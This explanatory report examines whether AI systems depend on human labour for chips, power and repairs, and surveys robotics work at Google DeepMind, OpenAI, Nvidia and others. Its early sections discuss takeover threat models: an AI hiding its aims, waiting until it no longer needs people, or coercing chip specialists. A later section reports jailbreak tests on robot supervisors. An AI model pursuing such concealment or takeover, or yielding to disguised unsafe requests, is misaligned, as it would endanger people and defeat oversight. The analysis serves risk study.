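# Robotics and Physical Automation at Frontier AI Developers and Big Technology Firms

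## Why AI systems need human workers, and which companies could change that

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train AI models at or near the limit of current general capability. They mostly sell software, which needs electricity and runs on chips and machines that people make, install and repair. Several of them now also work on robots, as do chip designers, carmakers, an online retailer and start-ups that build humanoids.

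AI systems would be physically self-sufficient if they could keep themselves supplied with chips, power and repairs without human labour. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says today's systems are "nowhere close". This matters to people who worry about catastrophic risk, because an AI system that cannot survive without human workers has a reason not to destroy them. How long that reason lasts depends partly on how much of this work companies automate.

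### What keeps a large model running

A trained model is a very large file of numbers. To answer a question, a computer loads those numbers into the memory of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and multiplies them. The biggest models need many GPUs at once, housed in racks of servers in a data centre with its own power distribution and cooling. Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, so pumps and fans have to run whenever the chips do. Power stations supply the electricity, mostly over a public grid that line workers and plant operators keep running.

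When a GPU fails, monitoring software can detect the fault and move the work to other machines, but a technician still has to fix the server. The technician finds the right rack, disconnects the cables (and, in many newer halls, the coolant hoses), slides the server out and swaps the faulty board for a spare. The data centre keeps a limited number of spares and orders more from a server manufacturer, whose workers assemble boards, power supplies and cooling parts from dozens of other suppliers. The GPU on the new board probably came from a TSMC chip factory, or fab, in Taiwan. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and those machines also break down and need their own engineers. Making the wafers requires high-purity quartz, which has to be mined. A GPU therefore depends on a great deal of what economists of automation call upstream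 labour, the work that goes into a product's parts, materials and machines before final assembly.

AI Impacts estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years, so even a data centre with no accidents needs a steady supply of new ones. Only a few firms, scattered around the world, are capable of each step in the supply chain, and much of what they know is in their engineers' heads. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published by the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs.

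Nobody has a good count of the people AI systems depend on. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of humans sustain the current AI population, and she wished that someone would map the whole chain and track how the number shrinks. Lee's examples show why the number is so large. A mine in Chile needs somebody on site, and a fibre cable in a crawl space needs somebody who can get into that space. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood*, an online essay on whether an advanced AI would keep humans around, proposes the cruder measure of how often data centres, long-range optical networks and power plants need a human to step in.

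### The dependence argument

The AI Impacts essay argues that this need for upkeep gives an AI a reason not to kill everyone. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts answers that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died at once, the grid would fail, parts would break with nobody to replace them, and the AI would stop working too. The essay concludes, "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI).

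The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals, since an AI indifferent to its own future would have no reason to mind the outcome. AI Impacts accepts this, and adds that without long-term goals there would also be less reason to expect an AI to seize power. It then considers the objection that a sufficiently capable AI could learn to run the supply chain itself. Perhaps it could, but until it had practised, it would be staking its future on untested skills. Robot hands as good as human ones would not be enough, because making chips also takes skills that most people lack. Practising would risk discovery, since people are far more likely to notice an AI running its own chip line or power grid than to notice that it is lying about its aims. If the AI instead tried to persuade or coerce the existing specialists, it would have to win over all of them, in many countries, for as long as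 it needed them.

*Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, by the blogger apxhard, argues that an AI that wants to protect itself will have to count power generation, cooling water and factories as part of itself, as well as data centres. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, studied with two colleagues whether an AI could wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate warming of the climate. He reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they found it would be very hard but could not rule it out. An AI would need to have the goal, control the relevant physical systems, win human help while hiding what it was doing, and carry on without human support. It would have to meet the last requirement before humanity was extinct, because scattered survivors would outlive the first attack and the AI would have to keep working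 after the society that maintained it had collapsed.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it mostly gives an AI a reason to wait until it can do without human workers. It also seems to overstate how soon an AI would need to replace them, since hardware that lasts five to seven years leaves some time to learn chipmaking, and a grid with no other customers would have power to spare. One reader commented on the AI Impacts essay that it made no real attempt to solve the problems as the AI would, and so missed partial remedies. Needing people also doesn't imply treating them well. In a discussion of *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, a post that calls the relationship between AI and humans symbiotic, a commenter pointed out that humans depend on animals and claimed that most animals are now livestock, which is true of large animals but not of all animals. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly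 take control of the world while still relying on humans for physical work.

Both camps agree that AI would probably depend on humans at first, but they disagree about how that dependence would end. According to The Spectator, even Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a new superintelligence would probably need humans initially.

### The reply: companies may end the dependence themselves

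AI Impacts imagines an AI that has to build its own supply chain while humans watch it with suspicion. The reply is that people will build the supply chain for ordinary commercial reasons, so the AI may never have to. Cotra (2026) makes this argument most clearly, in *Self-sufficient AI*. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their chips, factories and robots, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Reaching that point takes deployment as well as capability. If AI could run power stations but humans were still running them, the sudden loss of all humans could leave the AI in trouble.

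Cotra does not expect the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for to last. She wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that once AI can handle every part of its own production, AI companies, fabs and the makers of fab equipment "will race to automate their own activities" to work faster and cut costs. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years, because the industry is not a heavily regulated consumer business, it already automates as much of its own research as it can, and an AI company with slow suppliers could try to do their work itself. This could happen without any scheme by an AI. That weakens the safeguard that AI Impacts relied on, because nobody would raise the alarm at an AI learning to run a chip line if the chip company had bought it for that purpose.

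Some executives are enthusiastic about such a future. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that if people made the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, the robots might then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories, and so build more robots, chip plants and data centres. He gave no date for this. OpenAI's *Firmware Lead, Robotics* job listing gives a more modest near-term aim of robots "to support skilled workers to build our future infrastructure".

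Lee doubts that the profit motive would take automation far enough. In his debate with Cotra, he asked whether labor is what limits a chip fab's output. Fabs have presumably automated most routine tasks already, and the remaining staff are there to fix machines using knowledge that is hard to write down. Replacing them would save some salaries but might not speed up production. Cotra answered that the money is in building more fabs, since AI companies already strain TSMC's capacity. Clara Collier, the moderator, added that American efforts to bring chipmaking back to the US keep running short of trained people. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but he still suspected that the scarce input was expertise rather than manual labor.

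Collier raised a harder case, the thousands of upstream components that no one has much incentive to automate one by one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to automate these together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest, which could remain the cheapest arrangement for a very long time. So Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median forecast is fifty years. Lee seems right that full self-sufficiency depends on the last few per cent, but the risk changes well before that. Cotra noted that if AI came to need only a few thousand people, a small number of coerced or willing helpers might be enough.

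A law could in principle keep AI systems dependent on human workers. Readers of Understanding AI debated a ban on robots dexterous enough to maintain computers and other robots, and one supporter conceded that there would be strong economic incentives to break it.

### The robots that would have to do the work

Three kinds of robot matter here. A fixed industrial arm is bolted to the floor and repeats a programmed path, such as a line of welds on a car body. It is fast and precise as long as every part arrives in the expected place. A mobile warehouse robot is typically a wheeled machine that carries shelves or bins across a mapped floor, while people or separate arms do most of the picking. A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms, and hands or grippers, moves on legs or wheels, and is meant to work in spaces built for people. *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027*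 (2026) quotes Altman giving this reason for the shape: "The world is very much designed for people."

Writers disagree about whether the humanoid shape is worth its cost. Soft Machines' *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future*, a blog post on Altman's essay, calls it "profoundly unimaginative" to picture factories simply swapping workers for humanoids. Lee writes that for most tasks a simpler, cheaper and sturdier robot can already do 90 per cent of the work if a person sets the box of parts beside it. But many of the jobs that keep a data centre running are out of reach of a bolted-down arm. In an earlier article, Lee listed fixing overhead power lines and replacing failing servers among the tasks that few if any robots could manage.

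A humanoid robot moves using actuators, each of which combines the motor, gearing and sensors for one joint. Its degrees of freedom are the number of independent ways it can move. A simple gripper that only opens and closes has one, while a human hand has more than twenty, along with a dense array of touch sensors that Lee considers very hard to match. Wear is also a problem. Lee argues that a robot will not pay for itself if its elbow motor grinds down after a week and it has to go back to the factory. Robots therefore add to maintenance work before they reduce it. OpenAI, for example, advertised for a *Field Engineer* to keep its own robot workcells running.

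The software comes in layers. For example, in a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, two Google models controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, as it sorted car parts. One was an embodied reasoning model, which plans and checks a physical task in steps and leaves the movements to another controller. The other was a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers often train a VLA by imitation learning, in which the robot learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. They collect many of these recordings by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Companies also use teleoperation to do real work, so a video of a busy robot does not by itself show that the robot is acting alone.

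The work at Mercedes-Benz was kitting, which means picking loose parts and placing them in trays in the order the assembly line needs. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Передовые гуманоидные роботы уже трудятся на заводах Mercedes-Benz* (2026), reported a 96 per cent success rate and described the robot as autonomous. A success rate means little without the task, the number of attempts and the number of human interventions. Even taken at face value, 96 per cent is low for a factory. RBC-Ukraine's *Роботи опановують людську моторику* noted that people hardly ever make mistakes at such repetitive work, and that Google DeepMind expects the last 4 per cent to be the hardest.

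Claims about output and price need the same care. A production line's design capacity is how much it is meant to make in a year, which can be far more than it actually makes. A human-equivalent hour is the time a robot takes to do one hour of human work, so a robot working at half a person's speed needs two hours to deliver one.

### Which companies do what

Google focuses on robot software. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page describes its models as "the intelligence layer to power any kind of robot", and the company supplies them to Boston Dynamics, Agile Robots and Apptronik. RBC-Ukraine reports that version 2.5 runs on cloud servers. A robot that depends on this version could repair a data centre only if another data centre was running the model.

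OpenAI's position on robotics shifted within weeks. In October 2026 Altman was talking about the company's own humanoid, though *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026) reported that he said the "brain" is harder to make than the body. In November the company moved its robotics researchers onto other teams as its general-purpose models began to run robots, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026).

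| Company | Makes the control model | Makes the robot | Sells tools or chips | Uses robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini Robotics | No | Robot models for partners; rents out its own AI chips | In research |
| OpenAI | General models that also run robots | Humanoid in development | Access to its models | Workcells that gather training data |
| Tesla | For its own robot | Optimus humanoid | No | Car plants, mainly fixed arms |
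| Nvidia | GR00T models for humanoids | No | Chips and simulation software | In research |
| Amazon | For its own warehouses | Warehouse robots | Cloud computing and its own AI chips | Warehouses, on a very large scale |
| Meta | Research models | Humanoid research | No | In research |
| Microsoft | Research models | No | Cloud computing | In research |
| Anthropic | No dedicated robot model | No | Access to its Claude models | Experiments |
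| Xiaomi | An openly released VLA | Humanoid prototypes | No | Car and phone factories |
| Hyundai with Boston Dynamics | Its own, and Google's | Atlas humanoid, Spot four-legged robot | No | Hyundai car plants |
| Figure | Helix | Figure humanoids | No | Through customers such as BMW |
| Apptronik | Works with Google's | Apollo humanoid | No | Through customers such as Mercedes-Benz |

The table does not include TSMC and ASML, from the failed GPU example, or the electricity utilities. Google is an example of how far an AI company has got toward making its own AI chips. It designs them but still depends on TSMC to manufacture them.

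## Google DeepMind's robot models, from RT-2 to Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adapts models trained on text and images so that they can also control robots. Its best-known early result was RT-2 (Robotic Transformer 2) in 2023, and the paper on it introduced the term vision-language-action (VLA) model. Since March 2025 the laboratory has released the Gemini Robotics series, which adapts Google's general-purpose Gemini models in a similar way. Robots could not take over work as varied as repair if they needed a new program for every task, and VLAs are the main attempt to solve this problem.

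### How a language model comes to output movements

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a number. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next one, and repeats. A vision-language model also takes a picture as input, so it can answer a question about what is on a table, but its output is still text. A robot arm needs quantities that specify how far and in which direction to move the hand, how much to turn it, and how wide to open the gripper.

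In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) got round this by writing the quantities as text. They described each small movement of their robot, a wheeled machine with one arm and a two-finger gripper, with eight values. One marks whether the task is over, three give the change in the hand's position, three the change in its rotation, and one the gripper opening. They divided the range of each value except the end-of-task marker into 256 equal bins, numbered from 0 to 255. A movement then becomes a row of eight whole numbers, which the model can output as it would a sentence.

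Suppose the hand has to move 3 centimetres forward and 5 centimetres down towards an apple while turning 15 degrees, with the gripper fully open. If one step can cover at most 10 centimetres in any direction and 90 degrees around any axis (illustrative limits), the forward movement can range from −10 to +10 centimetres, a span of 20. A value of +3 is 13 centimetres above the bottom of that range, and 13/20 × 256 = 166.4, so it falls in bin 166. The same calculation gives the other numbers.

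| Part of the movement | Value wanted | Possible range | Number in the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of task? | No | No (0) or yes (1) | 0 |
| Forward | 3 cm | −10 to 10 cm | 166 |
| Sideways | 0 cm | −10 to 10 cm | 128 |
| Up | −5 cm | −10 to 10 cm | 64 |
| Tilt left or right | 0° | −90 to 90° | 128 |
| Tilt forward or back | 0° | −90 to 90° | 128 |
| Turn about the vertical axis | 15° | −90 to 90° | 149 |
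| Gripper opening | Fully open | Closed to fully open | 255 |

The model therefore has to output "0 166 128 64 128 128 149 255". Software on the robot then reverses the calculation. Each position bin is about 0.8 millimetres wide and the middle of bin 166 is at 3.01 centimetres, so the arm moves 3.01 centimetres forward. Rounding shifts the position by at most about 0.4 millimetres along each axis, which hardly matters when handling an apple.

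The numbers also have to correspond to tokens in the model's vocabulary. Brohan and colleagues built RT-2 on two Google vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. PaLI-X had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so they used those for the bin numbers. PaLM-E did not, so they reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to the bin numbers. Whenever the model was controlling a robot, they blocked all other tokens, because the robot could not execute them.

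Training then worked as it does for text. Brohan and colleagues had about 130,000 demonstrations, which people had recorded over 17 months by steering 13 robots around office kitchens. Each moment of a demonstration supplied a camera image, an instruction such as "pick up the apple", and the operator's movement, which the researchers converted into a string. They turned the instruction into a question about what the robot should do and trained the model to answer with the operator's string. In the same run, they kept training the model on pictures and text from the web so that it would not lose what it had already learned. They hoped that what it had learned from the web about apples or flags would carry over into movements, which only the robot data contained.

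The encoding is crude in that the training rule treats the bins as unrelated words, so when the right answer is 166, it counts 167 as no better than 20. It is also slow, since the model has to produce eight tokens for one small movement. The largest RT-2 had 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and was too big to run on the robot, so it ran on Google's servers and produced only one to three movements a second.

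Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials on real robots. On tasks from the training data, RT-2 was no better than RT-1, an earlier Google model without the web training, and both succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. With objects, backgrounds and rooms that were absent from the robot data, RT-2 averaged 62 per cent and RT-1 32 per cent. Unfamiliar rooms were the hardest, and in the most difficult of them RT-2 succeeded about a third of the time and RT-1 14 per cent. Some requests required knowledge that no demonstration contained, such as moving a drinks can to a picture of Taylor Swift. On these, the better version of RT-2 succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for RT-1. In one extra experiment, the researchers trained the model to write a short plan before moving, and it picked out a rock when it had a nail to hammer and no hammer.

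Web data did not teach RT-2 any new movements, though. It could reach for unfamiliar objects, but only with movements similar to those in its demonstrations, a limitation Brohan and colleagues acknowledged. This suggests that a model trained on repair manuals could still be unable to tighten a bolt without demonstrations of a similar movement. The gap between knowing about a task and being able to do it recurs in every later version.

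The robots in these tests came from Everyday Robots, a subsidiary that Google's parent company, Alphabet, closed in 2023. The Gemini Robotics models run on robots that other firms build.

### A planner and a controller

Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, announced the first version of Gemini Robotics in March 2025. Her announcement, *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025), introduced two models. Gemini Robotics is a VLA, built by adding movements to the kinds of output that Gemini 2.0 could produce. Gemini Robotics-ER is an embodied reasoning model that locates objects in three dimensions, judges where to hold them (a coffee mug by its handle, for instance) and writes code for a robot's existing controller.

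This version of the VLA produced a run of movements at a time, which roboticists call an action chunk, instead of a single small step. According to DeepMind's technical report, a large model ran on Google's servers, and a small decoder on the robot's own computer turned its output into movements. About a quarter of a second passed between the camera image and the movement, but because each chunk contained many movements, the arms could still receive 50 commands a second. Chunks hide the delay as long as nothing unexpected happens in the meantime.

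Parada reported that the VLA more than doubled the average performance of other leading VLAs on a test of generalisation to new objects, instructions and surroundings, and that the reasoning model succeeded two to three times as often as plain Gemini 2.0 when controlling a robot from start to finish. Her post doesn't give the success rates behind these ratios. Her demonstrations included folding origami and packing a snack into a Ziploc bag, which need far more delicate movements than RT-2's kitchen tasks. Most of the training data came from one type of robot, ALOHA 2, which has two arms with simple grippers.

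Version 1.5 followed in September 2025. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, Parada (2025) described how the two models now worked together. If a robot is asked to sort rubbish according to local rules, the reasoning model searches the web for the rules, looks at the objects and writes a list of steps. It passes the steps to the VLA one at a time in ordinary language, checks the result and moves on. The VLA also writes text before it moves. Asked to sort laundry by colour, it writes that white clothes go in the white bin, then that the red sweater goes in the black one, and then that the hand should bring the sweater closer. This is similar to the written plan in the RT-2 rock experiment, but the VLA now does it routinely. Parada presents it as a gain in transparency, since people can read the steps, but she doesn't report any test of whether the written steps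 determine the movements.

The other addition was transfer between robot bodies. Parada wrote that tasks which only ALOHA 2 had practised also worked on Apollo, Apptronik's humanoid, and on a pair of Franka arms, and vice versa. If this holds up, a company could change its robots without recording every skill again, which would be a major commercial advantage. Her post gives examples of transfer but no success rates. Its only figures are for the reasoning model, which had a higher combined score than OpenAI's GPT-5 on 15 academic benchmarks. Those benchmarks test pointing at things and answering questions about pictures and videos, so a high score is weak evidence that a robot can finish a job.

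Google DeepMind also upgraded its reasoning model in April 2026. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) gives reading a pressure gauge as an example of its use. This is more relevant to maintaining infrastructure than folding origami is, because much maintenance starts with someone walking around and reading instruments.

### Version 2: whole bodies, hands and grippers

Earlier versions of Gemini Robotics controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, also controls the legs. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) described a demonstration in which Apollo 2 was asked to put a watering can in a green bin on a bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, stepped over to the shelves and put it in the bin. She conceded that the robots still needed to get faster.

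A video of one watering can doesn't show how often this works, but DeepMind published success rates for version 2, which Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists by robot and hand.

| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | Picking up objects from a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking up objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| | Picking up objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
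| Apollo humanoid, Sharpa five-fingered hands | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Closing a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Franka Duo arms, two-finger grippers | General picking and placing | 74.2% |
| | Kitting assorted tools | 78.9% |
| | Precise insertion | 89.6% |

Innovation Post doesn't give the number of attempts, but the five results for the Sharpa hands are all multiples of four, which would fit 25 attempts per task. If so, the true success rate for screwing in a bulb, reported as 36 per cent, could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 55 per cent. The difference between 36 and 92 per cent is too big to be chance.

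Most of the hand tasks have much lower success rates than the gripper tasks, probably for several reasons, including the number of joints to control. In RT-2's encoding, a two-finger gripper adds one number to each movement, while the Sharpa hand, with 22 degrees of freedom, would add 22, any of which can be wrong. If each joint were independently right 99 per cent of the time, all 22 would be right only about 80 per cent of the time. This exaggerates the problem, because real finger joints move together and can tolerate small errors, but it illustrates why extra joints make control harder.

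The gripper also makes the physics simpler. Its two flat pads clamp a part firmly, so inserting the part mostly requires moving the arm accurately, which robot arms have done well for decades. A five-fingered hand holds an object at several small points, any of which can slip. To screw in a bulb, it has to let go and take hold again many times, and the bulb may shift each time. There is probably also more training data for grippers, since the first Gemini Robotics learned mainly from a robot that had them. Grippers are easier to demonstrate with because an operator only has to open and close them, while a five-fingered hand needs software that maps human fingers onto mechanical ones of a different size and shape.

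A humanoid also has to keep its balance while it works, whereas the Franka arms stand on a fixed base. Chen and colleagues, who experimented with a smaller humanoid, point out that leg movements keep shifting the camera's view, the hand's position and its contact with the object, even when the robot is working at a table. Bending down presumably makes this worse, and picking objects up from the floor had the weakest of the three picking results.

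The humanoid with hands did about as well as the gripper at plain picking, scoring 68.4 per cent from a table and 76.3 per cent from a shelf, against the gripper's 74.2 per cent. The hands did worse on fiddly tasks, but DeepMind gave them different tasks from the grippers, so the figures can't separate the effect of the hand from the difficulty of the task. The most useful comparison is between unscrewing the bulb and screwing it in, because the hand and the object stay the same. Unscrewing starts with the bulb already lined up in its thread, while screwing it in requires the robot to find the thread, start straight and stop when the bulb is tight. The hand can evidently turn a bulb, so most of the failures at screwing it in probably come from alignment and from judging when to stop.

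Gemini Robotics ER 2, the new reasoning model, judges when a robot should stop. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) gives the example of tightening a light bulb, where the robot must verify that the task is complete before going on. The paper reports two tests on video. In the first, the model had to say how far along a task was, in five bands of 20 per cent each, and it was right 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. In the second, it had to find the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was right 91.3 per cent of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of a second is harmless when closing a drawer but can easily overfill a cup.

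Hansen and Xu also tested the planner with a person steering the robot in place of the VLA, which sensibly separates the planner's mistakes from most of the VLA's. ER 2 beat ER 1.6 in this setup, with a real VLA, and in simulation. ER 2 can also direct several robots at once, stop a humanoid when a person comes near, and read ten types of instrument, including digital displays, rulers and liquid thermometers.

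### A model that runs on the robot

The third model of the July release, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, for places where the network is slow or absent. Parada reported that it could adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot had a different shape, sensors and degrees of freedom.

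A robot may begin to learn a task from a handful of examples, but it needs more than that to become reliable. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more was needed with an on-device Gemini model. The work came mainly from the University of California, Berkeley, with co-authors at Google DeepMind and Nvidia, so it is not fully independent. The researchers gave a G1 humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree three tasks: packing an object into a box, fitting a bottle into a cup carrier, and passing a plate from one hand to the other. For each task, a person in a virtual reality headset recorded two hours of demonstrations.

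Chen and colleagues could not inspect Google's model. They sent their data to Google's fine-tuning service and got back an adapted model that produced movement in 1.6-second chunks. A separate controller handled the legs and balance. After this first round of training, the model clearly beat π0.5, an openly released VLA from the start-up Physical Intelligence trained on the same demonstrations, but it still failed too often on the harder tasks.

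The researchers then had the robot learn from its own attempts. It tried each task 100 times, and a scoring model graded how well each stretch of movement went. They had calibrated this model with 100 human judgments about which of two attempts was better. They compared each stretch with others that had started from similar positions, marked the best 30 per cent as "positive" and the rest as "negative", and sent everything back to Google for another round of training. Each mark was an extra token in the training examples. When they ran the robot again, they always supplied the "positive" token, which steered the model towards the kind of movement that had scored well.

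After two rounds, success rates were close to 100 per cent, measured over 100 attempts per task. That is far better than DeepMind's figures for version 2, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable because the robot had practised these tasks in the same setting. Chen and colleagues show that a general model can become a dependable specialist at a task with a few hours of a person's time and a few hundred attempts. That is practical for a factory that repeats one task thousands of times, but not for a repair technician, who meets hundreds of different faults, some only once, and cannot run 100 practice attempts on each.

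### Version 2.5: faster, more reliable and harder to trick

Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced the current version on 10 November 2026 as the company's most capable VLA. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), DeepMind tested it in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Depending on the task, its success rate was 30 to 100 per cent higher than earlier versions', and it finished 20 to 30 per cent faster.

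These gains are relative, so a rise of 100 per cent means that the success rate doubled, and a doubled rate can still be low. If version 2.5 improved on the 36 per cent for screwing in a bulb by the reported range, it would now succeed 47 to 72 per cent of the time. A task at 92 per cent cannot rise by 30 per cent, so the big gains must come from tasks that used to fail often. The speed figures are also relative. A task that took a minute might now take 42 to 48 seconds, but nobody can work out the human-equivalent hours without a human time for comparison. On its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page, Google DeepMind claims "human-level dexterity" with 22-degree-of-freedom hands. In July, Parada had described that as something DeepMind was still working towards, and relative gains alone can't show that it has got there.

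The best absolute figure for 2.5, 96 per cent in the Mercedes-Benz kitting trial, came after extra training for that job. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays a report by the technology site Ars Technica, Parada says developers must choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do many different things. This fits what Chen and colleagues found. The trade-off is a serious obstacle to hopes that one model will soon do all the physical work behind AI, since that work needs both accuracy and versatility.

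Google's newest general model, Gemini 4 Argon, helped develop Gemini Robotics 2.5. It generated thousands of simulations from real camera data, which gave the VLA more varied situations to learn from, and helped investigate why tasks had failed. This is a small example of AI speeding up the development of robots, though DeepMind's reported results don't show how much of the improvement came from Argon's help. Argon also supervises the robot's decisions, as ER 2 did before.

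The supervisor needs to resist jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get an AI system to do something it should refuse. With a robot, a successful jailbreak results in a physical action. DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open set of 1,500 prompts that disguise unsafe requests in dozens of scenes, named after its earlier ASIMOV safety tests. Infobae reports that Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of the attempts and ER 2 resisted 82 per cent, while UA.News gives 98.8 and 73.5 per cent. The figures may come from different parts of the test, but neither outlet explains the difference.

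If every prompt counts equally, the number of successful tricks out of 1,500 fell from roughly 270 to 8 by Infobae's figures, or from about 400 to 18 by UA.News's. But DeepMind built the model, wrote the test and did the scoring, and Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified the results. A fixed list of prompts is also a weak test of how the model would handle an attacker who keeps trying new wordings until one works. For a robot in a warehouse with public access, one success in a few hundred attempts may be too many.

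DeepMind also tested accidental harm. Version 2.5 checks the robot's reasoning for hazards while it acts, and Infobae reports that safe completion of tasks rose by 33 per cent with obstacles nearby and 43 per cent with people nearby. Version 2 had come with another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, predicts that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Asking for help is good design in a factory, but it makes the robot's safety depend partly on somebody being there to answer.

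### Supplying the model for other firms' robots

Parada wants to make software "that can be used by every robot", according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, so Google leaves building the robots to its partners. Besides Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots, Google has worked with Agility Robots and Enchanted Tools, which were among the early testers of the first reasoning model. Innovation Post reports that DeepMind works with more than 100 selected testers, from large automation companies to start-ups, and runs an accelerator programme for robotics start-ups.

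Any developer can use the reasoning model ER 2 through Google's public programming interface, and it can direct any VLA or even a robot's ordinary navigation software. Hansen and Xu demonstrated this by having it send Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a bag of popcorn. Access to the VLAs is much more restricted. When version 2 came out, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* page offered a waiting list to companies that wanted to test the models. Version 2.5 is available only to partners, and Infobae reports that Google has announced neither a price nor a date for general release. Public results on version 2.5 will therefore come mostly from Google and its partners for some time.

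This strategy spares Google the cost of building humanoid factories and gives its model many kinds of robot body to learn from, which helps it carry skills between them. Robot makers get a model that few of them could afford to train. But Google can't make its partners' robot hands stronger or their actuators last longer, and it doesn't decide how many robots they build. Its partners also aren't locked in, and Boston Dynamics, for example, develops its own control models as well.

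Where the model runs matters for physical self-sufficiency. Version 2.5's reliance on the cloud also adds a delay to every command, as UA.News notes. Action chunks cover some of that delay, but a robot partway through a chunk reacts late if a part slips or a person steps in. If the connection fails, the robot stops being useful. A robot with the on-device model could keep working through a network failure, when a data centre or power line might need repair, but it would still depend on servers to learn anything new. Chen and colleagues had to send their robot's experience to Google after every round, and Google's service retrained the model from its original state each time.

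## How robots are trained: human demonstrations, simulation and Nvidia's tools

Chen and colleagues' humanoid learned from hours of demonstrations that a person had to record. Language model developers could collect their training data from the web, where people had already published trillions of words. People don't leave a similar record of the grip force and wrist angles they use to tighten a bolt, so robot developers have to make their own data. They steer robots remotely, film people at work, simulate robots, and let real robots practise.

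Data from one robot also transfers poorly to other robots. *GR00T N1* (2025), Nvidia's paper on the first of its GR00T models for humanoids, calls the existing collections "data islands" because robots differ in their control modes, among other things. These collections are also small compared with the text used to train language models. Nvidia's latest model, GR00T 2, trained on 23,500 hours of teleoperation, according to the Russian site iXBT in *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026). In RT-2's encoding, with eight tokens per movement and three movements a second, those hours would come to about 2 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on about 15 trillion tokens of text, more than 7,000 times as many. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the camera images, which also carry information.

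### Teleoperation

An operator steers the robot with a headset, hand controllers or a pair of matching arms while software records the camera images, the position of every joint and the command sent to the robot at each instant. This is the most useful kind of data because it contains the commands the model will later have to output, for the same robot body. But it is slow to collect, and every operator needs a robot.

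*FOMI* (2026) compared teleoperation with a device that records a person's demonstrations without a robot. In ten minutes, people recorded 8.4 demonstrations by teleoperation and 17.8 with the device. The researchers then adapted π0.5, the open model that Chen and colleagues had also tested, using 25 demonstrations per task. The model succeeded 70.5 per cent of the time with teleoperated demonstrations and 42 per cent with robot-free ones. Its success rate rose to 59.1 per cent with 50 robot-free demonstrations and 78.4 per cent with 100. Recording 25 teleoperated demonstrations takes about as long as recording 50 robot-free ones, roughly half an hour, so teleoperation gave the better result for that amount of work. However, a company can hand out many of the devices without buying more robots.

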